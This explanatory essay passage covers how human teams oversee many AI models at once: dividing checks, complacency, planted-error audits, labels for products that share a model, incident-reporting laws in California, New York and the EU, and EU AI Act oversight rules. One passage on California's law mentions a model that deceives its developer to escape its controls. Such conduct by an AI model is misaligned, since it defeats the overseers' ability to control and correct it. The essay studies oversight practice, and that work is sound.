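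People may well generalize too little when two brands use the same model. They can't respond to a connection they don't know about, and a different name, colour scheme and company all suggest a different system. But this is an inference from how companies use models. None of the experiments described so far showed people one model under two brands, so it isn't known how much distrust they would carry over, or whether they would carry over more if both products were labelled with the model they use.

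## Consequences for people who oversee many AI systems

A hospital, bank or government office may run several AI models at once, with a small team to check their work. The team can't check everything, so it chooses what to check partly by how much it trusts each model. If one model's failure makes the team wary of all of them, it will spend more time checking good outputs and have less time to catch bad ones.

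### Where to spend the checks

In an invented example, a team runs five models that each produce 100 outputs a day. One model is wrong 30 percent of the time and the other four are each wrong 2 percent of the time. That makes 38 errors a day, 30 of them from the weak model. The team has time to check 100 outputs a day. Suppose for now that a check always finds any error in the output.

| Checks on the weak model | Checks on each good model | Errors found, out of 38 | Chance of seeing an error on the first day if a good model's error rate jumps to 30% |
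|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 7.6 | 99.9% |
| 60 | 10 | 18.8 | 97% |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 0% |

A team that distrusts all five models alike will check them equally, much as people in the laboratory divided their attention evenly between good and bad displays. It will find about 11 fewer errors a day than a team that makes 60 of its checks on the weak model.

Equal checking is still the right way to start, because the team doesn't yet know which model is weak. Twenty checks on each model will find about six errors from the weak one and usually no more than one from each of the others. After that, the team has little reason to keep checking them equally.

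Moving all 100 checks to the weak model would find the most errors today, but the team would no longer be checking the other four. If an update or a new kind of customer question made one of them as bad as the weak model, the team would find out without checks only when somebody complained. Ten checks a day would almost certainly turn up an error on the first day, so cutting the checks on a good model from 20 to 10 would remove very little protection.

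The team shouldn't react to every error in a good model. Even if nothing has changed, ten checks on each of the four good models will turn up at least one error on more than half of all days. At least two errors from the same model in one day are a better signal. The chance of this is 1.6 percent if the model is still wrong 2 percent of the time, and 85 percent if it is now wrong 30 percent of the time. A smaller decline takes longer to show. If the error rate rose from 2 to 6 percent, the team would expect nine errors from that model in 15 days instead of three.

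Overseers should also consider how much harm an error would do when deciding which systems to check. Suppose the weak model drafts appointment letters and one of the good ones suggests drug doses. The weak model is wrong 15 times as often, but checking the dosing model prevents more harm if a wrong dose does more than 15 times as much harm as a wrong letter.

Sometimes the team should stop using the weak model. If the other four could take over its work and stay as accurate, all 500 outputs would contain about ten errors before any checking, compared with the roughly 19 that get past the team every day with the 60-and-10 split.

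### When failures are rare

In practice, people overlook many errors. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, where the automation failed only twice, just 34 percent of participants caught the miss.

Participants who didn't notice the failures came to trust the automation more, while those who noticed them trusted it less. An overseer who remembers no failures may therefore simply not have noticed them. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a feed has missed something today. If she has a 34 percent chance of noticing a miss, then noticing nothing should lower her estimate only to about 40 percent.

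Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little and missing its failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews earlier research on complacency and reports that it is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

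A team with many good models may therefore miss a bad one. This is the opposite of the pull-down effect, but it can come from the same habit of judging the systems as a group. If one model is wrong 30 percent of the time and the rest are wrong 2 percent of the time, the average error rate is 7.6 percent for five models, 3.4 percent for 20 and under 2.6 percent for 50. A manager who sees only the average for 50 models would not know that one of them is wrong so often.

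With few checks per model, the bad one is hard to find even if the team looks at each model separately. If the team splits 100 checks a day among 20 models, each model gets five. The bad model has about a one in six chance of passing all five, and on most days at least one good model will fail a check. The team needs to add up results over several days before it ranks the models.

These detection rates come from people watching feeds, and it is unclear how far they apply to people checking a language model's answers. Someone checking a single answer should be more alert than someone who has watched a screen for half an hour, but a wrong answer in fluent prose may be harder to spot than a missed target.

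A team can measure the share of errors its checkers catch by planting some errors itself. If it slips 30 wrong answers into the queue and the checkers catch 10, they are probably catching about a third of the real errors too. Finding four real errors would then suggest that there were about 12 in the outputs they checked. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

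### A separate record for each model

The most obvious remedy is to record each model's results separately, so that nobody has to remember which one failed. The drone experiments only partly support this, because people who had accuracy figures and feedback still checked drones that never made mistakes. A team might do better to calculate the number of checks for each model from its record, instead of showing people the record and letting them decide. The drone experiments didn't test this, and they didn't use language models.

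The record should separate false alarms from misses. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, to miss as few critical events as possible. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes the same approach in software that looks for underwater mines. Suppose one model that screens payments for fraud raises ten false alarms a week and misses nothing, while another raises none and misses five frauds. The second makes half as many errors, but most banks would rather have the first.

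It takes time to build a record showing that a model is reliable. To be 95 percent confident that a model is wrong less than 2 percent of the time, a team needs to see about 150 correct outputs in a row. At ten checks a day, that takes 15 days. The developer may replace the model in the meantime, so each entry in the record should include the model's version.

A team should also record how its members use each model, because their stated trust may not predict it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 US Army aviators as they managed four tasks at once in a simulator. The aviators could hand any of the tasks to automation, which was 70 percent reliable in some trials and 90 percent in others. They used it about equally at both levels. Neither their general trust in automation nor their trust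 ratings after each trial predicted how much they used it.

The aviators' tasks and workload mattered more. They were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management to the automation than communications or system monitoring, and when their workload was high, they were more likely to accept a prompt to use it. A manager who surveyed them about trust would have learned little about whether they were using the automation too much or too little.

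The study was small, and each trial lasted only about five minutes, which may be too short for participants to tell 70 percent reliability from 90 percent. All the automation within a trial had the same reliability, so the study did not test whether a bad aid affects the use of a good one. Even so, recording use takes little effort for a team whose models already run on computers.

### Labels for products that share a model

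A team can't tell from a record that two of its products share a fault if only one has shown it so far. Suppose three of the team's five products run on the same underlying model, and one of them starts counting public holidays as working days when it calculates deadlines. If each product is labeled with its model, the team knows to test the other two first. It can give each of them 20 deadline questions with known answers and find out the same afternoon whether they have the same fault.

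Without labels, the team may assume the fault affects only one product and miss it in two others, or it may test all four remaining products, which takes twice as long as testing those two. Labels therefore help prevent both too little and too much distrust.

In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, readers worried less about a second algorithm once they knew that a different contractor had built it and that it had little in common with the first. This gives some reason to think that people would respond to labels. But those readers were rating systems they would never use, and a professional who sees a model's name on a dashboard every day may stop noticing it.

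Labels could also reassure people too much. Models from rival companies often make the same mistakes, and a model may have learned from another company's model but have a different name. A product with a different label therefore still needs testing, though the label is a reason to test it later.

### Incident reports that name the model

A team can check its own products for faults, but it depends on other people to report faults elsewhere. A useful report would give the model, its version, the kind of task and the suspected cause, so that the team could work out which of its products to test.

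New laws in California and New York require developers to report some incidents, but those reports will be of little help to a team that oversees many AI systems. Both laws cover "frontier models", which California defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, contains the text of California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains New York's.

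| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty applies | Now | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Required contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four |
| Open to public records requests | No | No |
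| Published summary | Yearly from 2027, anonymized | Yearly from 2028, anonymized |

Neither list of required contents includes the model's name or version. A developer may well include them in the description, and the state can ask for them. But the report stays with the authorities, and California's law allows them to share it only with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, not with a hospital that runs the same model.

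The laws also cover only very serious events. In California, a "critical safety incident" involves death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage), or a model that deceives its own developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The hacking incidents of 2026 would probably not have counted, since they caused no known injuries and no damage on that scale. A model that gives patients the wrong deadline certainly wouldn't count.

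Anonymized summaries could even spread distrust. Suppose a summary reveals that one of ten developers' models caused a serious incident. A team that uses five of those models cannot tell which to test, so it must test all five or ignore the warning. If the summary named the model, the team could test that one and any products built on it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer may report sooner and more fully if its rivals and customers won't read the report, and because a public description of a security flaw can help attackers before anyone has fixed it. Both laws require officials to leave out of the published summaries anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. But a model's name and version often won't help attackers. The authorities could send those two facts and the type of failure to organizations that use the model, and keep the rest confidential.

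The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the report must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Companies must also submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and give users and downstream developers a clear way to report incidents to them.

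The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a different form, meant for "high-risk" systems such as those that help employers choose staff. It has fields for the system's name, model and software version, but no separate field for an underlying general-purpose model. If two recruitment products from different companies ran on the same language model and failed in the same way, an official could receive two reports that shared only the description of the failure. Adding a field for the underlying model would let the official connect them.

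### Distrusting everything for a while

Suppose a model has just failed and nobody knows why. Should the team stop using all the others until it finds out?

A second product can be worth pausing even if it probably doesn't share the first one's fault. If pausing it for a day costs $1,000 in extra staff time, and letting it run for a day with the fault would cost $20,000, then pausing is worthwhile when the chance that it shares the fault is more than 5 percent. An overseer who is 90 percent sure that the product is fine would therefore still be right to pause it.

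The shared cause may also lie outside the models. Anthropic and Meta both connected their hacking incidents to evaluation partners, so a team testing several unrelated models in one faulty environment would have had good reason to stop every test.

Stopping every system also does harm. If a model is wrong 2 percent of the time and the person who takes over its work is wrong 10 percent of the time, the pause adds eight errors per 100 outputs. In the simulator experiment by Ranes and colleagues, aviators scored about one point higher for each extra 10 percent of the time they used the automation, even though it was only 70 or 90 percent reliable.

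Frequent pauses would also lose their effect. People who experience many false alarms respond more slowly to later ones or ignore them, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the cry wolf phenomenon. Staff who must stop work whenever any AI system fails anywhere may start looking for ways around the rule.

A general pause is therefore sensible when the team can name a fault that the systems might share and a test that would rule it out. The nuclear operators in the opening section have both, and they have 24 hours to finish the test. If a team says only that AI is unreliable, no test result can end the pause, and good systems may sit unused for months. A team should also exempt products that have recently done well on the kind of task on which the other system failed.

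### Training

The plant operators and fighter pilots suggest that experience with particular machines helps people judge them separately. General knowledge about AI seems to help less, since high scorers on Longoni and colleagues' AI test responded much as low scorers did. Practice with the models a team runs is therefore more promising than a course on how language models work. The practice would include some planted failures in one model while the others work normally. This would be a new use for the method, since the pilots were supervising drones and the plant operators were supervising pumps and heaters.

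The EU requires companies that provide or use AI systems to support "AI literacy" among their staff, taking into account what the systems are for. Under an amendment published in July 2026, companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A company could therefore comply by offering a general course that leaves its staff no better at telling a good model from a bad one.

### What human oversight promises

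The EU's AI Act also regulates human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

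Neither article applies yet. The July amendment postponed both from August 2026 because the technical standards for compliance weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, gives 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

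Article 14 sets oversight requirements for each system separately. One person could oversee 20 systems, understand each of them and have a stop button for every one, but have time to check only a few outputs from each. Article 26 might prevent this, since an overseer with so little time arguably lacks the support it requires, but only if a regulator interpreted it that way. Article 14 also covers the risk of relying too much on a system, but not the risk of rejecting a good system because another one failed. An overseer who properly understood each system's abilities would avoid both mistakes, but the gauge experiments suggest that accurate information alone doesn't produce that understanding.

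Human oversight may reassure the public long before it works. In one of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, people expected far fewer errors from an algorithm when an official would make the final decision, although they had no evidence that the official would catch its mistakes. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." That is his opinion, but it is consistent with what the participants expected.

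This gives companies an easy way to win back trust after another company's AI fails, by announcing that a person reviews their own system's decisions. That would be true even of the team that checks its five models equally and lets about 30 of 38 errors through each day. Customers could judge the claim much better if the company also published how many outputs its reviewers check and what share of planted errors they catch.
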